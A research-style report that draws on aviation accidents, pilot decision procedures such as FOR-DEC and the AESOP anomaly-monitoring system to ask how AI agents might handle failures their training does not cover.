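# Structured decision procedures for AI agents facing novel failures

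## When neither training nor a checklist covers the failure

A structured decision procedure is a fixed order of steps for choosing an action, without prescribing the action itself. A checklist is a written list of actions for a failure that somebody foresaw. Airlines teach their pilots both. In one of the decision procedures, FOR-DEC, pilots consider the facts, the options, and the risks and benefits, then decide, carry out the decision and check the result. AI agents, software systems that pursue a task by choosing actions and observing the results, can also meet failures that neither their training nor any written instructions cover. It is an open question whether a procedure like the pilots' would help them.

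### United Airlines flight 232

On 19 July 1989, a DC-10 flying from Denver to Chicago lost all three hydraulic systems that move its control surfaces. *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines Flight 232* (1990), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), traces the loss to a fan disk in the tail engine that broke apart in cruise. Fragments cut the lines of two systems, and the engine's break-up tore away parts of the third. A DC-10 has no manual controls as a backup.

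The crew began with the checklist for shutting down a failed engine, which was the right one for the engine. While working through it, the second officer noticed that hydraulic pressure and quantity both read zero. The first officer then reported that he could not control the aircraft, which had started a descending turn to the right. The captain took over, but the aircraft did not respond to him either. He reduced thrust on the left engine, and the wings began to level. From then on, the crew flew with the throttles of the two wing engines, using unequal thrust to turn and changes in total thrust to climb or descend.

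The crew also tried the remedies they knew. They deployed an airstream-driven generator that powers a backup hydraulic pump, but got no hydraulic power. They radioed the airline's maintenance base in San Francisco, but the staff there could offer nothing new. A DC-10 instructor travelling as a passenger came forward and worked the throttles, one in each hand. Forty-four minutes after the engine failed, the aircraft reached a closed runway at Sioux City, Iowa, at about 215 knots and sinking at 1,620 feet per minute. The right wing tip struck first. Of the 296 people aboard, 111 died, 47 had serious injuries (one of them died a month later), 125 had minor injuries and 13 had none.

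No procedure existed because the manufacturer, the Federal Aviation Administration and the airline all considered a total loss of hydraulic control too remote to need one. The closest training the crew had was a simulator exercise in which two of the three hydraulic systems fail and the third still moves the controls. After the accident, the NTSB had line captains, instructors and test pilots fly the same profile in a simulator. They could control speed, touchdown point, direction or sink rate individually, but controlling all of them at once was virtually impossible, partly because a change of thrust took up to 20 to 40 seconds to take effect. The Board concluded that crews could not have learned to land the aircraft safely in that state, and that this crew's performance "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations".

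The flight is much better evidence that some failures fall outside both training and checklists than that any particular method solves this problem. On the cockpit recording, the pilots discuss procedures, possible solutions and courses of action. The NTSB took this as a sign of the value of cockpit resource management, a training in teamwork that United had run for a decade. But the Board was judging one crew, with no untrained crew for comparison, and it praised the crew's cooperation, not a fixed sequence of steps.

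The failure was new to the DC-10 pilots, and their manuals didn't cover it, but it had happened before. In 1985 a Boeing 747 in Japan lost all four of its hydraulic systems, and its crew also tried to steer with engine power; more than 500 people died. After the Sioux City accident, the manufacturer sent DC-10 operators a letter with advice drawn from the simulator trials, which made the failure slightly less novel for the next crew.

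### Skills, rules and knowledge

The pilots had no rules left to apply, in the sense of "rules" that Jens Rasmussen defined in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983). Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, wanted to predict how the staff of highly automated plants would behave in rare accidents, and he distinguished three levels of behaviour.

Skill-based behaviour, such as riding a bicycle, runs smoothly and without conscious control once a person has formed an intention. Rule-based behaviour puts such skills in sequence under a stored rule, which the person may have worked out from earlier successes or received as an instruction or recipe. Knowledge-based behaviour begins where no rule is available. The person then has to state the goal explicitly, consider different plans and test each against the goal, either by trying it or by predicting its effects from a mental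 model of the system. Roth, Klein and Ernst (2021), in *Aviation Decision Making and Situation Awareness Study*, give examples from driving. The hand and foot movements that control the car are skill-based, stopping at a stop sign is rule-based, and working out a new route when a street is closed is knowledge-based.

The levels also differ in what a person takes from the same piece of information. Rasmussen gives the example of a flow meter beside a valve. An operator who is holding the flow at a set point treats the needle as a continuous error signal and keeps correcting. The same needle can also trigger a rule that the meter should be recalibrated if it does not read zero when the valve is closed. If recalibrating doesn't change the reading, the rule no longer helps, and the operator has to think about pipes and flows and may suspect a leak. Rasmussen argued that a reading that only triggers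 rules cannot be used to generate a new rule or to predict how the system will respond to an unfamiliar disturbance.

Learned responses are mostly skill-based and partly rule-based, since people know many rules that nobody wrote down. Checklists are rule-based. A structured decision procedure is harder to classify because it is a rule in the sense that it is a memorised sequence, but most of its steps (establish the facts, think of options, estimate the risks) require knowledge-based reasoning. It seems most accurate to call it a rule for starting that reasoning and keeping it in order.

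There is some reason to think that people need such a rule. Rasmussen's earlier model, the decision ladder, sets out the full path from noticing a problem, through assessing the situation and choosing a goal, to planning and acting. Roth and colleagues write that experienced workers rarely take every step. They recognise a state and jump straight to a response, and they may skip steps even in unfamiliar situations. Skipping steps makes experts fast in familiar situations, but in an unfamiliar one it leads them to a response that belongs to a different situation.

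Rasmussen built the ladder from what plant operators and maintenance technicians said aloud as they worked, so extending his levels to AI agents is an analogy. It holds reasonably well if the levels describe whether an action depends on a practised pattern, a stored rule, or a prediction made for that situation. Appearances are an unreliable guide to the level, because a language-model agent (a large language model that acts through software tools and sees the results of its actions) can write several paragraphs of reasoning and still be reproducing a familiar pattern.

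### When a rule fires in the wrong place

People reach for rules whether or not one fits, so the lack of a suitable rule is only half of the difficulty. *The interrelatedness of error prevention and error management* repeats the observation that it is human nature to look for packaged answers, which are quick and take little effort. The same article separates slips, where an action does not go as planned, from mistakes, where the plan itself is inadequate. Someone who carries out the wrong rule perfectly has made a mistake, and carrying it out perfectly does not make the mistake easier to notice.

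In *Examining flight time, cognitive reflection, workload, stress and metacognition on decision making*, Mohan, Simonovic and colleagues use the term "rule fragility" for the tendency of rule-based decisions to fail or be misapplied in certain situations. Even a good rule can fail when the case lacks a condition that the rule's author took for granted. Mohan and colleagues cite experimental work in which more complex situations made such failures more likely, with uncertainty and rapid change both contributing. Unforeseen failures tend to unfold under the same conditions.

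Rasmussen quotes operators' testimony about the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which shows how rules can fail in situations they weren't written for. One operator told Congress that the plant's indicators were designed for anticipated accidents and could lead to wrong inferences in others. He had read a high level on one gauge as a sign of too much water in the system, because that was what it meant in the emergency procedure. A colleague explained that the operators had been trying to decide which of several procedures applied, when nobody had written one for what was happening. Rasmussen comments that people find it hard to stop searching for a rule that doesn't exist.

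Mohan and colleagues attribute crews' decisions on two flights to the same fast, experience-based recognition of a situation. In 1989 the crew of a British Midland 737 misjudged which engine was in trouble, shut down the healthy one, and crashed at Kegworth in England. When the engine-restart checklist failed over New York in 2009, the captain gave up on it and landed the aircraft on the Hudson River. The recognition was correct only in the second case, and it is hard for a crew to know from inside the cockpit whether theirs is correct.

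### What counts as a novel failure for an AI agent

In this report, a failure is novel if the agent has neither a learned response that fits it nor a written procedure for it. Novelty is relative to the agent, so a fault that every human administrator knows is novel to an agent that never encountered it in training and has no document about it. The fault stops being novel once somebody supplies the document. The definition specifies a response that fits because an agent nearly always has some response, so requiring it to have none would be far too strict.

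Three situations satisfy the definition, and they make different demands. Imagine an agent that looks after a company's servers.

- **Nothing similar.** A storage device returns an error that appears in no manual and resembles nothing in the agent's training. The agent lacks knowledge, and its first need is probably to get some, or to find a person who has it.
- **Familiar parts in a new combination.** A disk is full and a password has expired. The agent has dealt with each many times, and its usual cure for a full disk is to delete the oldest backups. But the expired password has stopped new backups for a month, so the old ones are the only copies left. Everything the agent needs to know is available to it, and the danger lies in how the two facts interact.
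- **False familiarity.** A payment request times out. This usually means a busy network, and the agent's learned response is to try again. This time the payment went through and only the confirmation got lost, so each retry pays the supplier once more.

Flight 232 is closest to the new combination, because its crew had trained for a failed engine and for the loss of two hydraulic systems, but never for the loss of every hydraulic system. The Three Mile Island gauge is a case of false familiarity, which is the hardest situation for any decision procedure because an agent that believes it knows the answer has no reason to start the procedure.

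### A known route and a blocked road

Concepts from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from reward, help explain more exactly why learned responses fail here. A cached value is a stored estimate of how good an action has generally been, which the agent uses without working out what the action would do now. Model-based planning means choosing actions by predicting their results with a model of the environment.

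Suppose a delivery agent knows three routes to a customer, taking 10, 15 and 25 minutes. The two faster routes cross the same bridge, five minutes from the depot. One morning the bridge is closed. An agent that drives up to it, turns back and takes the long route needs 35 minutes.

If the agent relies on cached values, it holds one number per route and always takes the route with the lowest. After each trip it corrects the number for the route it tried, by the usual rule

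$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(t - Q)$$

where $Q$ is the stored time, $t$ the time the trip actually took, and $\alpha$ a learning rate between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the estimate for the fastest route creeps up from 10 to 12.5, then to 14.75, and so on. The agent makes nine wasted trips by that route and seven by the middle one before both estimates exceed 25 and it settles on the long way round. A faster learner does better, but even with $\alpha = 1$, where a single trip overwrites the old estimate entirely, it drives to the closed bridge twice. Nothing in its numbers records that the two routes share a bridge.

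An agent with a map removes the bridge from the map, sees that both shorter routes are gone, and takes the long route from then on. The example adapts a maze task associated with the psychologist Edward Tolman, which *Goals and Habits in the Brain* uses to explain the same contrast. In that task, a boulder blocks either the shortest path alone or both of the shorter paths, and only a system that consults a model can tell which detour remains open. In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, a simulated agent that updated its model at the barrier and recomputed its values took the new shortest path on the next trial. *Mice identify subgoal locations through an action-driven mapping process* compares similar algorithms as accounts of how mice behave after an obstacle disappears. The cached-value learner had to gradually adjust its estimates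 for 944 pairs of place and action, while the planner revised its map immediately on visiting a place.

Such mazes make planning look more effective than it would be in most real systems, because they offer few moves and the agent can see exactly what has changed. Neither is true of a server or an aircraft, and a planner with a wrong map will predict wrong results just as easily. A language-model agent's equivalent of a cached route time is its learned tendency to take whichever action has usually followed similar-looking situations. That tendency can also fail to account for the closed bridge.

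Planning also has to be triggered. According to *Solving the detour problem in navigation*, an animal whose path is blocked must detect the change, inhibit its current plan, and choose another route, which may at first lead away from the goal. A decision procedure is meant to get an AI agent to take much the same steps by instructing it to do so.

The blocked road is easier than a real novel failure in one respect, however, because the three routes were on the map before the bridge closed and the agent only had to choose again among them. Roth and colleagues note that economists and decision theorists often define decision making as a choice between given alternatives, whereas researchers who study decisions in the field include coming up with the alternatives. In this wider sense, an option is any course of action under consideration, including waiting, gathering information or handing the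 decision to a person. A self-generated option is one that the agent proposed itself rather than took from a list supplied in advance. For example, the delivery agent might phone the customer and arrange to meet on the near side of the river, which is an option it could not find by searching its road map.

The controller gave the crew of flight 232 two options for where to land, first Des Moines and then Sioux City. The crew came up with the option of steering with the throttles themselves, and without it they could not have reached either airport.

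Can a fixed sequence of steps make up for gaps in an AI agent's training? And does the sequence still work when the agent has to invent the options it chooses among?

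## The decision procedures pilots use, and the evidence for them

### FOR-DEC step by step

In autumn 1992 Lufthansa formed a working group, with experts from the German Aerospace Center, to find a way to teach what it knew about cockpit teamwork. Hans-Jürgen Hörmann of the Center proposed six stages that a crew should follow to reach a decision. The group created the mnemonic FOR-DEC to help pilots remember the stages and attached a question to each part, as Soll, Proske and colleagues describe in *Decision-Making Tools for Aeronautical Teams* (2016).

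1. Facts: "What's the matter?" The crew establishes what has happened.
2. Options: "What kind of possibilities do we have?" The crew collects possible responses.
3. Risks and benefits: "What pleads for what?" The crew compares the options.
4. Decision: "What are we going to do?" The crew picks the most suitable option and, in Hörmann's version, a back-up as well.
5. Execution: "Who does what, when, and how?" The crew plans the action and carries it out.
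6. Check: "Is everything still ok?" The crew watches whether the action works and whether the situation has changed. If something has changed, the crew goes round again.

The working group put the hyphen in FOR-DEC to make pilots stop before deciding and ask whether anything essential is missing and whether they have considered all the available information. Some users also take it as the point where the team's discussion ends and the captain decides. According to Soll and colleagues, many people now leave the hyphen out and write FORDEC.

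Beyond Lufthansa, several European airlines use the procedure, medical courses teach it, and German nuclear power plants require it in exceptional occurrences. People can use it in such different workplaces because it contains nothing about aircraft, patients or reactors, but for the same reason it gives them very little help with the content of each step. For example, the second step is to identify the possibilities, and a crew that cannot think of any gets no further guidance.

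### Hapag-Lloyd flight 3378

On 12 July 2000, the landing gear of a Hapag-Lloyd airliner would not retract after take-off from Crete. The crew flew on towards Hannover with the wheels down, which greatly increased fuel consumption, and chose Vienna as an alternate airport. They never discussed turning back. The copilot then calculated that they had less fuel than they had thought, but they continued towards Vienna, passing other airports where they could have landed. They declared an emergency only when the engines stopped. The captain, who was very experienced, glided the aircraft to a landing 600 metres short of the runway. The aircraft was badly damaged, but injuries were few and minor.

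The Austrian investigators listed "a lack of developing alternative strategies to overcome the fuel problem" among the causes. The copilot had done the calculation, so the crew had the information, but they needed to stop and ask what else they could do about the result. The second question in FOR-DEC is meant to make a crew do this, and the last should make them do it again when the numbers change.

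A single accident is limited evidence. A landing gear that stays down isn't a novel failure in this report's sense, and one of the pilots whom Soll and colleagues later questioned had met the same fault on a German domestic flight. His crew had no time pressure and went through FOR-DEC. They first thought of turning back, but rejected the idea and flew on to their destination with enough fuel in reserve. Both crews decided to continue, but the domestic crew had considered the alternative and had enough fuel. Nobody can know whether the Hapag-Lloyd crew, who were set on reaching Vienna, would have taken a list of options seriously.

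### DODAR, DECIDE and SHOR

Pilots can choose from many such acronyms. British Airways and CityJet use DODAR. Ludwig Benner published DECIDE in 1975 for emergencies with hazardous materials. SHOR came out of US Air Force tactical command. *The evaluation of the decision making processes employed by cadet pilots* (2006) explains that decisions there had to keep pace with events in nearly real time. The table adapts a comparison by Soll and colleagues.

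| Task | FOR-DEC | DODAR | DECIDE | SHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice a change | (assumed) | (assumed) | Detect | Stimuli |
| Work out what is happening | Facts | Diagnosis | Estimate, Choose | Hypotheses |
| Find options | Options | Options | Identify | Options |
| Weigh them | Risks and benefits | (in the last step) | (no separate step) | (within Options) |
| Decide | Decision | Decision | (no separate step) | (no separate step) |
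| Act | Execution | Assign tasks | Do | Response |
| Check | Check | Review and risk assessment | Evaluate | (none) |

The "Choose" step in DECIDE is for choosing a goal, but the name is misleading because the step comes before the user has identified any actions. A later variant, DESIDE, calls it "Set safety objectives", which is clearer. FOR-DEC has no step for setting a goal, and participants in a workshop held by Soll and colleagues complained about that. The goal is usually obvious for an aircraft, but it may be much less obvious for an AI agent that has to weigh a customer's deadline against the safety of a database.

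DODAR brings up risk only after the crew has decided and assigned the tasks. A crew can think about risk earlier, but the acronym doesn't prompt it to. SHOR ends with the response and has no step for checking the result. That omission is easier to defend in a fast tactical exchange, where the next stimulus arrives at once, than in a server failure whose consequences may appear a day later.

Like FOR-DEC, the other three tell the user to look for options without explaining how to find them.

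### Has anyone seen this before?

Pilots told Soll and colleagues that they were sometimes expected to use FOR-DEC when a written procedure already specified what to do. Two extended versions of FOR-DEC are meant to prevent this.

PRO FOR!DEC adds a preliminary phase to FOR-DEC. P stands for problem and procedures. The crew says aloud what the problem is, judges how urgent it is, and looks for an existing procedure. If there is one, they apply it at once and can use FOR-DEC later for whatever it leaves open. R stands for roles and O for operations, meaning that somebody flies the aircraft before anybody starts to deliberate.

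FOReDEC comes from the airline Luxair. The small "e" stands for experience, the step where the crew asks, "Have we seen this before?" The designers placed it after the first three steps so that a remembered case wouldn't bias how the crew collects facts. A crew that knows a workable solution can then move faster.

Luxair also tells its crews how to move between procedures and deliberation. In a classroom example, the cabin pressure starts to fluctuate and the first officer works through the appropriate checklist. When the pressurisation then fails altogether, another set of written procedures applies. Once the aircraft has descended to about 10,000 feet, the technical problem is under control, but no checklist covers whether to continue or divert, so the crew uses FOReDEC for that question only. Novelty can therefore arise partway through an event that began routinely.

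Together, these two additions let a crew check whether a failure is novel in this report's sense, and an agent could make the same check. An agent that can search its documentation can fairly easily look for a written procedure, but judging whether a past case really matches is harder. The agent in the earlier payment example, for instance, would say that it had seen many timeouts before and would retry the payment.

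Luxair introduced FOReDEC in classrooms in 2014 and then began evaluating it in simulators. Soll and colleagues were still waiting for the results when they wrote.

### What pilots think of FOR-DEC

Soll and colleagues e-mailed a short questionnaire to about 20 experienced pilots and asked them to pass it on. Fourteen men replied, twelve of them captains, and nobody knows how many others received it. All fourteen said they had used FOR-DEC successfully at least once. Eleven said it helped when a situation was complex or needed structure, and eight mentioned that it needed enough time. Ten wanted a shorter version for urgent cases.

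The researchers also raised the subject at a workshop of 20 people from aviation, medicine, engineering and other fields where mistakes are dangerous. The participants liked the structure of FOR-DEC, but three of the four discussion groups thought it lacked a place for experience, emotion or intuition.

From these answers, Soll and colleagues derived three conditions for using FOR-DEC: there is no clear procedure, time pressure is not critical, and a wrong decision would have severe consequences. One pilot gave the example of a fire on board, where the crew must land at the nearest possible airport and discussing options would only make matters worse. But another said he had more often failed to use FOR-DEC when he should have than used it when he shouldn't have.

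An AI agent will probably have enough time for the procedure more often than a crew does, since a language model can write through the six headings in a minute or less. Gathering the facts may still take much longer, and a fault can spread in the meantime. Other benefits the pilots named depend on having a crew, so an agent working alone doesn't get them. For example, the procedure gives a copilot an accepted way to speak up and lets a captain withdraw a decision without losing authority.

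The most serious complaint came from pilots the researchers had heard in simulator sessions before the survey. They said that crews use FOR-DEC more to justify decisions than to make them, and often skip the final check because they feel an urge to act. They also described crews performing the procedure for the examiner, by asking for weather reports from half of Europe when landing at Cologne. These crews go through the steps in the right order, but the steps don't affect what they do. The same could easily happen with a language-model agent, because its written reasoning may not reflect how it chose its action.

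Fourteen self-selected volunteers can describe how a tool is used and misused, but they cannot establish whether it improves decisions. Soll and colleagues acknowledge this clearly, and they knew of no study of whether any such procedure helps in daily flying.

### Asking pilots to rate procedures

Li and Harris (2005), in *Aeronautical decision making*, had 60 instructor pilots at the air force academy in Taiwan rate five procedures, including SHOR, FOR-DEC and DESIDE, using written scenarios that covered six types of decision. The instructors preferred SHOR for urgent situations and DESIDE for decisions that needed fuller consideration and allowed more time.

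In *Understanding pilots' cognitive processes for making in-flight decisions under stress*, 157 pilots from a Boeing 747 fleet rated four decision procedures across six scenarios and found FOR-DEC the most applicable. Li's *The application of aeronautical decision-making support systems for improving pilots' performance* also reports that pilots considered FOR-DEC the best, regardless of how much time was available.

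The two groups may have disagreed because fighter and airline flying differ, or because they knew different acronyms. Either way, the ratings measure how suitable a procedure looks to people reading about an emergency. The pilots recommended practising FOR-DEC in a simulator before relying on it, which suggests they knew that a procedure that looks suitable on paper may not work in a real emergency.

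### Trying the procedures in a simulator

Li, Leung and colleagues (2023) had ten participants fly a simulated emergency (smoke in the cargo hold) once with each of three procedures: DECIDE, CLEAR and DOGAM. CLEAR got the best scores for situational awareness and workload, though the researchers judged the three comparable on both. Participants took longest to fix the problem when using DOGAM. In interviews, they suggested that DECIDE demanded a lot of mental effort and that DOGAM might encourage people to follow their own ideas.

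This experiment is weak evidence about novel failures, because cargo smoke is a standard emergency and anyone who flies it three times is no longer surprised by the third. Every participant used a procedure in every session, so the experiment also can't show whether any of the procedures is better than none.

An older experiment did include an untrained group. Li, Harris and Hsieh, in *The Evaluation of 'Product' and 'Process' of In-flight Decision-making Training* (2006), randomly assigned 21 of 41 Taiwanese air force cadets to a four-hour course on SHOR and DESIDE and gave the other 20 no course. Before and after the course, both groups flew three kinds of emergency in a simulator, and an instructor rated them from 1 to 9 on how well they assessed the situation and managed risk, and on how long they took to respond.

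The most informative comparison is how much the trained and untrained cadets improved, because both groups might improve with practice. The table gives the probability of seeing a difference in improvement at least as large as the one observed if the course had no effect. Researchers usually count probabilities below 0.05 as significant.

| Emergency flown after the course | Situation assessment | Risk management |
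|---|---|---|
| Engine trouble at 500 feet, which needs fast recognition | 0.195 | 0.142 |
| Low fuel and worsening weather, with no prescribed response | 0.046 | 0.008 |
| Nose-gear warning before landing, which needs creative problem-solving | 0.092 | 0.045 |

The course seems to have helped most in situations where the cadets had no ready response. In *The evaluation of the effect of a short aeronautical decision-making training program*, Li and Harris (2008) conclude from the experiment that such training demonstrably improves decisions but usually makes them slower.

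That is the best evidence for these procedures, but it has several weaknesses. The researchers classed the nose-gear warning as a creative problem, but it is hardly an unforeseen failure. The cadets averaged 292 flying hours, so the result may not apply to experts. The ratings measure the quality of the cadets' assessments, which is only indirectly related to whether an aircraft lands safely. The course also taught several theories of decision making, so the acronyms may not account for all of the improvement. The pattern was partly reversed on the written tests, where the trained group gained significantly more at assessing the engine trouble but not on the creative problem. The published table of results also contradicts the text beside it in two places, which is a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

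### The Man4Gen experiment

Man4Gen, a European research project on highly automated airliners, came closer to studying a failure for which crews are unprepared. In *Training Sensemaking for the Modern Flight Deck* (2017), Mohrmann and Field tested a procedure that the project had developed as an alternative to FOR-DEC and DODAR. They revised their analysis in 2026.

They argue that the established procedures start by identifying the failure and then proceed linearly, which works only when there is a single, recognisable failure. Most also don't help crews gain time, although one version of DODAR starts with a T for time. In earlier simulations, crews who performed poorly had often felt pressed to land as soon as possible, and ended up trying to understand the problem during the approach, when they were busiest.

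The Man4Gen procedure has six phases. The crew stabilises the flight path, deals with immediate threats and makes a short-term plan that gives it more time. It then identifies the situation, takes appropriate action and makes a long-term plan, repeating these last three phases as it learns more. The procedure differs less from FOR-DEC than it appears to. Soll and colleagues note that instructors already teach crews to repeat FOR-DEC's final check, so a crew that goes through FOR-DEC once and stops is using it badly.

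Fourteen two-pilot crews flew the test. Three had no training in the procedure, and seven had a two-hour session, a practice flight and a reference card. The other four had similar training and also had a cockpit display that showed risks. During the climb, the oil in one engine began to overheat. Lightning then damaged the thrust control of the other engine. That engine then ran at either near-maximum power or idle, depending on whether the crew had extended the wing slats or the landing gear. The automatic thrust system worked in some modes and disconnected in others. A thunderstorm was approaching the departure airport. The crews had several hours of fuel, and the experimenters told them to take as much time as they needed.

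Mohrmann and Field scored each crew on 30 desirable decisions and actions, though no crew could achieve all of them because some belonged to alternative solutions. They found no clear difference between the groups. The individual scores in their appendix average 65% for the untrained crews, 65% for the crews trained in the procedure, and 74% for those who also had the display.

The training did not produce the intended behaviour. The crews with training alone spent about three minutes longer on immediate threats than the untrained crews, and there was weak evidence that they spent less time identifying the situation. Most of the crews with training remembered the procedure only partway through the flight, and some then repeated steps they had already taken. Mohrmann and Field plausibly blame the short training, but an airline that taught a procedure in an afternoon would have the same difficulty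 when its crews needed it years later.

Across all the crews, those who spent more time on the later phases and cycled through them more often tended to manage the route better. Those who spent longer on short-term planning tended to do worse. None of these relationships remained significant after the researchers corrected for the large number they tested. Managing the route well could also be the cause rather than the effect, since a crew that is coping well has more time to think ahead.

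The experiment was much too small to show that the procedure doesn't work. Recordings from three more untrained crews were incomplete, and the remaining crews were split between two simulators in two countries. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that teaching a sensible list of steps will make much difference by itself. An AI agent can have the list in its instructions at every step, so it should be less likely than a pilot to forget that the procedure exists, but it may still follow it badly.

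### Klein's objection: experts rarely compare

Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision model is a more basic reason to doubt procedures like FOR-DEC. Klein, a psychologist, studied how experienced people make decisions in the field and found that they seldom compare several options.

Simpson's *Naturalistic Decision Making in Aviation Environments* (2001), a report for Australia's defence research organisation, describes three variants of the model. In the simplest, a pilot recognises the situation and acts. For example, a pilot who sees a familiar pattern of instrument readings knows straight away that ice is forming in the carburettor. Recognising the situation also gives the pilot sensible goals, cues to watch and an expectation of what comes next. In the second variant, the pilot first imagines the action to see whether it would work. In the third, this mental simulation reveals a flaw,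 and the pilot modifies the action or drops it and considers the next. The pilot examines only one option at a time and stops at the first that is good enough.

If this is how experts decide, following the O and R steps of FOR-DEC means giving up a fast method for a slow one. Simpson collects evidence against doing so. In a 1984 experiment, training in analytical methods did not improve people's decisions under time pressure. Other researchers found that intuitive judgement could outperform analysis and that analytical errors, though rarer, tended to be more serious. Even engineers under no time pressure relied heavily on recognition. A later section covers experiments on how good people's first options are.

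Two things weaken the objection. First, much of the research Simpson cites concerns formal methods in which people score every option on every relevant dimension. FOR-DEC asks for far less, although Simpson does count DECIDE among the structured approaches he criticises. Second, the model describes how experts decide, and the fact that they don't normally compare options doesn't show that they would decide worse if they did. The Hapag-Lloyd crew's persistence with Vienna illustrates how stopping at the first acceptable option can go wrong.

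The usual reply is that recognition helps least when nothing is familiar. Simpson accepts this, saying that pilots can use recognition as long as they can match the situation to something they have experienced or learned. FOReDEC allows for both cases, and the "e" in its acronym was partly inspired by Klein's work. A crew that recognises the situation can take a shorter route, while other crews continue through the remaining steps.

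*Pilot decision-making during a dual engine failure on take-off* gives some direct support for the premise. Researchers asked eight airline pilots how they would respond if birds disabled both engines at 2,800 feet. None had experienced this in flight, and only two had experienced any double engine failure in a simulator. They could draw little on recognizing the situation, so they relied on checklists and their training for the loss of one engine. The 2009 landing on the Hudson, on which the researchers based the scenario, shows why that can be dangerous. The crew turned to a checklist written for failures above 20,000 feet and had time for only a third of it. They lost 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines that could not be restarted.

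But the interviews are also evidence against the reply. When these pilots ran out of direct experience, they looked for the most similar thing they knew, and the study gives no evidence that listing and comparing options would have worked better in so little time. Klein's model already accounts for this, since a decision maker in an unfamiliar situation looks for more information until some part of it becomes recognisable.

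There is fairly good reason to believe that recognition weakens in unfamiliar failures, but much less reason to believe that a structured procedure makes up for the loss. The cadets' simulator results suggest that it does, but their written tests partly contradict those results, and the Man4Gen crews with training alone did no better than those without.

The two sides agree that the crew should gather facts when the situation is unfamiliar and think through the consequences of an action before taking it. They disagree about whether the crew should compare several options or consider one at a time and accept the first that is workable. None of these experiments compared the two methods in a failure that was new to the pilots.

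## Recognising a new failure and gaining time to decide

A crew first has to notice that its usual responses no longer fit, and then it needs time to think, whether it compares several options or tests one at a time. Some crews in the Man4Gen simulations remembered their procedure late, and others left themselves too little time.

An AI agent could avoid having to recognise new failures by running a decision procedure before every action, but that is too slow for a drone and expensive for a software agent that takes hundreds of routine steps. The alternative is a runtime monitor, which watches a system in operation and raises an alarm when conditions look abnormal. The agent then deliberates only after an alarm, so it won't deliberate about a failure that the monitor misses. It also needs a state in which it can safely delay acting, because a drone keeps flying during the four seconds it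 might spend deliberating.

### AESOP

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system for robots that combines a monitor with a way of gaining time to decide. Its language models are long out of date, but it is still a good starting point because its designers treated the delay in deciding as part of the control problem.

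Before deployment, the designers collect observations from periods when the robot worked reliably. A language model turns a description of each one into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that descriptions with similar meanings lie close together. In operation, AESOP embeds each new observation and compares it with the stored ones. In the simplest version, the anomaly score is

$$s(e_t) = -\max_i \frac{e_i^\top e_t}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_t\rVert}$$

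where $e_t$ is the new embedding and the $e_i$ are the stored ones. The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The score is therefore −1 for a perfect match and rises as the closest stored observation becomes less similar.

To set the alarm threshold, the designers score each stored observation against all the others, but not against itself, because it would match perfectly. They then choose a quantile of these scores as the threshold. If they choose the 95% quantile, 5% of the stored observations score above it and would raise an alarm.

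An anomaly here is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data on which the system was shown to be reliable, but it may be harmless. For example, a keyboard on the floor set off the detector in one test flight. AESOP therefore passes each anomaly to a second, slower language model, which receives a description of the scene and a list of possible interventions, then either picks one or lets the flight continue.

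The slow model needs seconds to answer, and meanwhile the drone might fly past the point from which it could still reach the chosen landing site. AESOP's controller prevents this by planning several routes at once. One leads to the goal, and each of the others ends in a recovery region, such as a parking lot where the drone can land. The controller recomputes the routes at every time step under two constraints:

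- All the routes must begin with the same action, so that the next move always leaves some recovery route open.
- The recovery routes must coincide for their first $K$ time steps, where $K$ is the longest the slow model should take.

After an alarm, the drone follows the shared stretch, and at the end of it every recovery region in the plan is still within reach. The drone usually slows down while it waits, because flying slower keeps more landing sites reachable.

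Sinha and colleagues prove that if the controller can find such a plan at the start, at least one recovery region always remains reachable, and the drone arrives in the region the slow model chooses within $T+1$ steps of the alarm, where $T$ is the length of the plan. The proof shows that if a plan works at one step, the drone can follow the rest of it at the next step and stay in the region where it ends. This requires each recovery region to be control invariant, meaning that from every state in the region, some permitted action keeps the system there. The states in which a drone has landed satisfy this condition. The proof also assumes that the slow model answers within $K$ steps and that the drone moves as the controller predicts.

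### How well AESOP worked

The researchers tested detection on 18,400 written scenarios for an air taxi. With the threshold at the 95% quantile, a small embedding model classified 93% of the observations correctly, compared with 86% for GPT-4 reasoning step by step. GPT-4 did better at judging whether an anomaly required a fallback, an action that keeps the system safe when the normal plan can't be trusted. It called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. When it had to answer without reasoning first, it caught only 65% of the dangerous ones.

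In 500 simulated flights, a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment. One planner looked for a recovery route only after the slow model had answered, and it reached the chosen region in 15% of flights. Another kept recovery routes open but ignored the model's delay, and it reached the region in 23%. AESOP reached it in every flight.

The 100% was guaranteed because the simulation met the assumptions of the proof. It also measures only whether the drone reached the region the language model chose, not whether that choice was right. The 23% is more informative because it shows that a system can have good fallbacks and still lose them while it decides which to use.

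On a real drone, the slow model was GPT-3.5, which took 3.1 seconds on average over 500 trial queries. The researchers set $K$ to 4.3 seconds (86 time steps of 0.05 seconds), the 95% quantile of the response times, so about one answer in twenty would come too late for the guarantee to apply. No answers came too late in the test flights. GPT-4 took about 19 seconds, too long for the drone's ten-second planning horizon.

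The designers define AESOP's recovery regions in advance, so the system can only choose from a list. A later system, FORTRESS, tries to remove this limitation. A predefined list would have been little use to the crew of flight 232, who had to invent a way of steering before they could fly to any region on it.

### One false alarm a second

AESOP's detector can check about 20 observations a second on the drone's computer. With the threshold at the 95% quantile, 5% of normal observations exceed it. If the checks were independent, normal operation would raise

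$$20 \times 0.05 = 1$$

false alarm a second on average. The probability of no alarm in $n$ checks would be $0.95^n$, which is 36% for one second and 0.6% for five. After each alarm the drone would wait about 3.1 seconds for the slow model, then fly normally for about one second before the next. It would spend roughly three quarters of its time waiting. (For the real drone, the researchers instead chose a threshold that caught at least 90% of the anomalies in a calibration set.)

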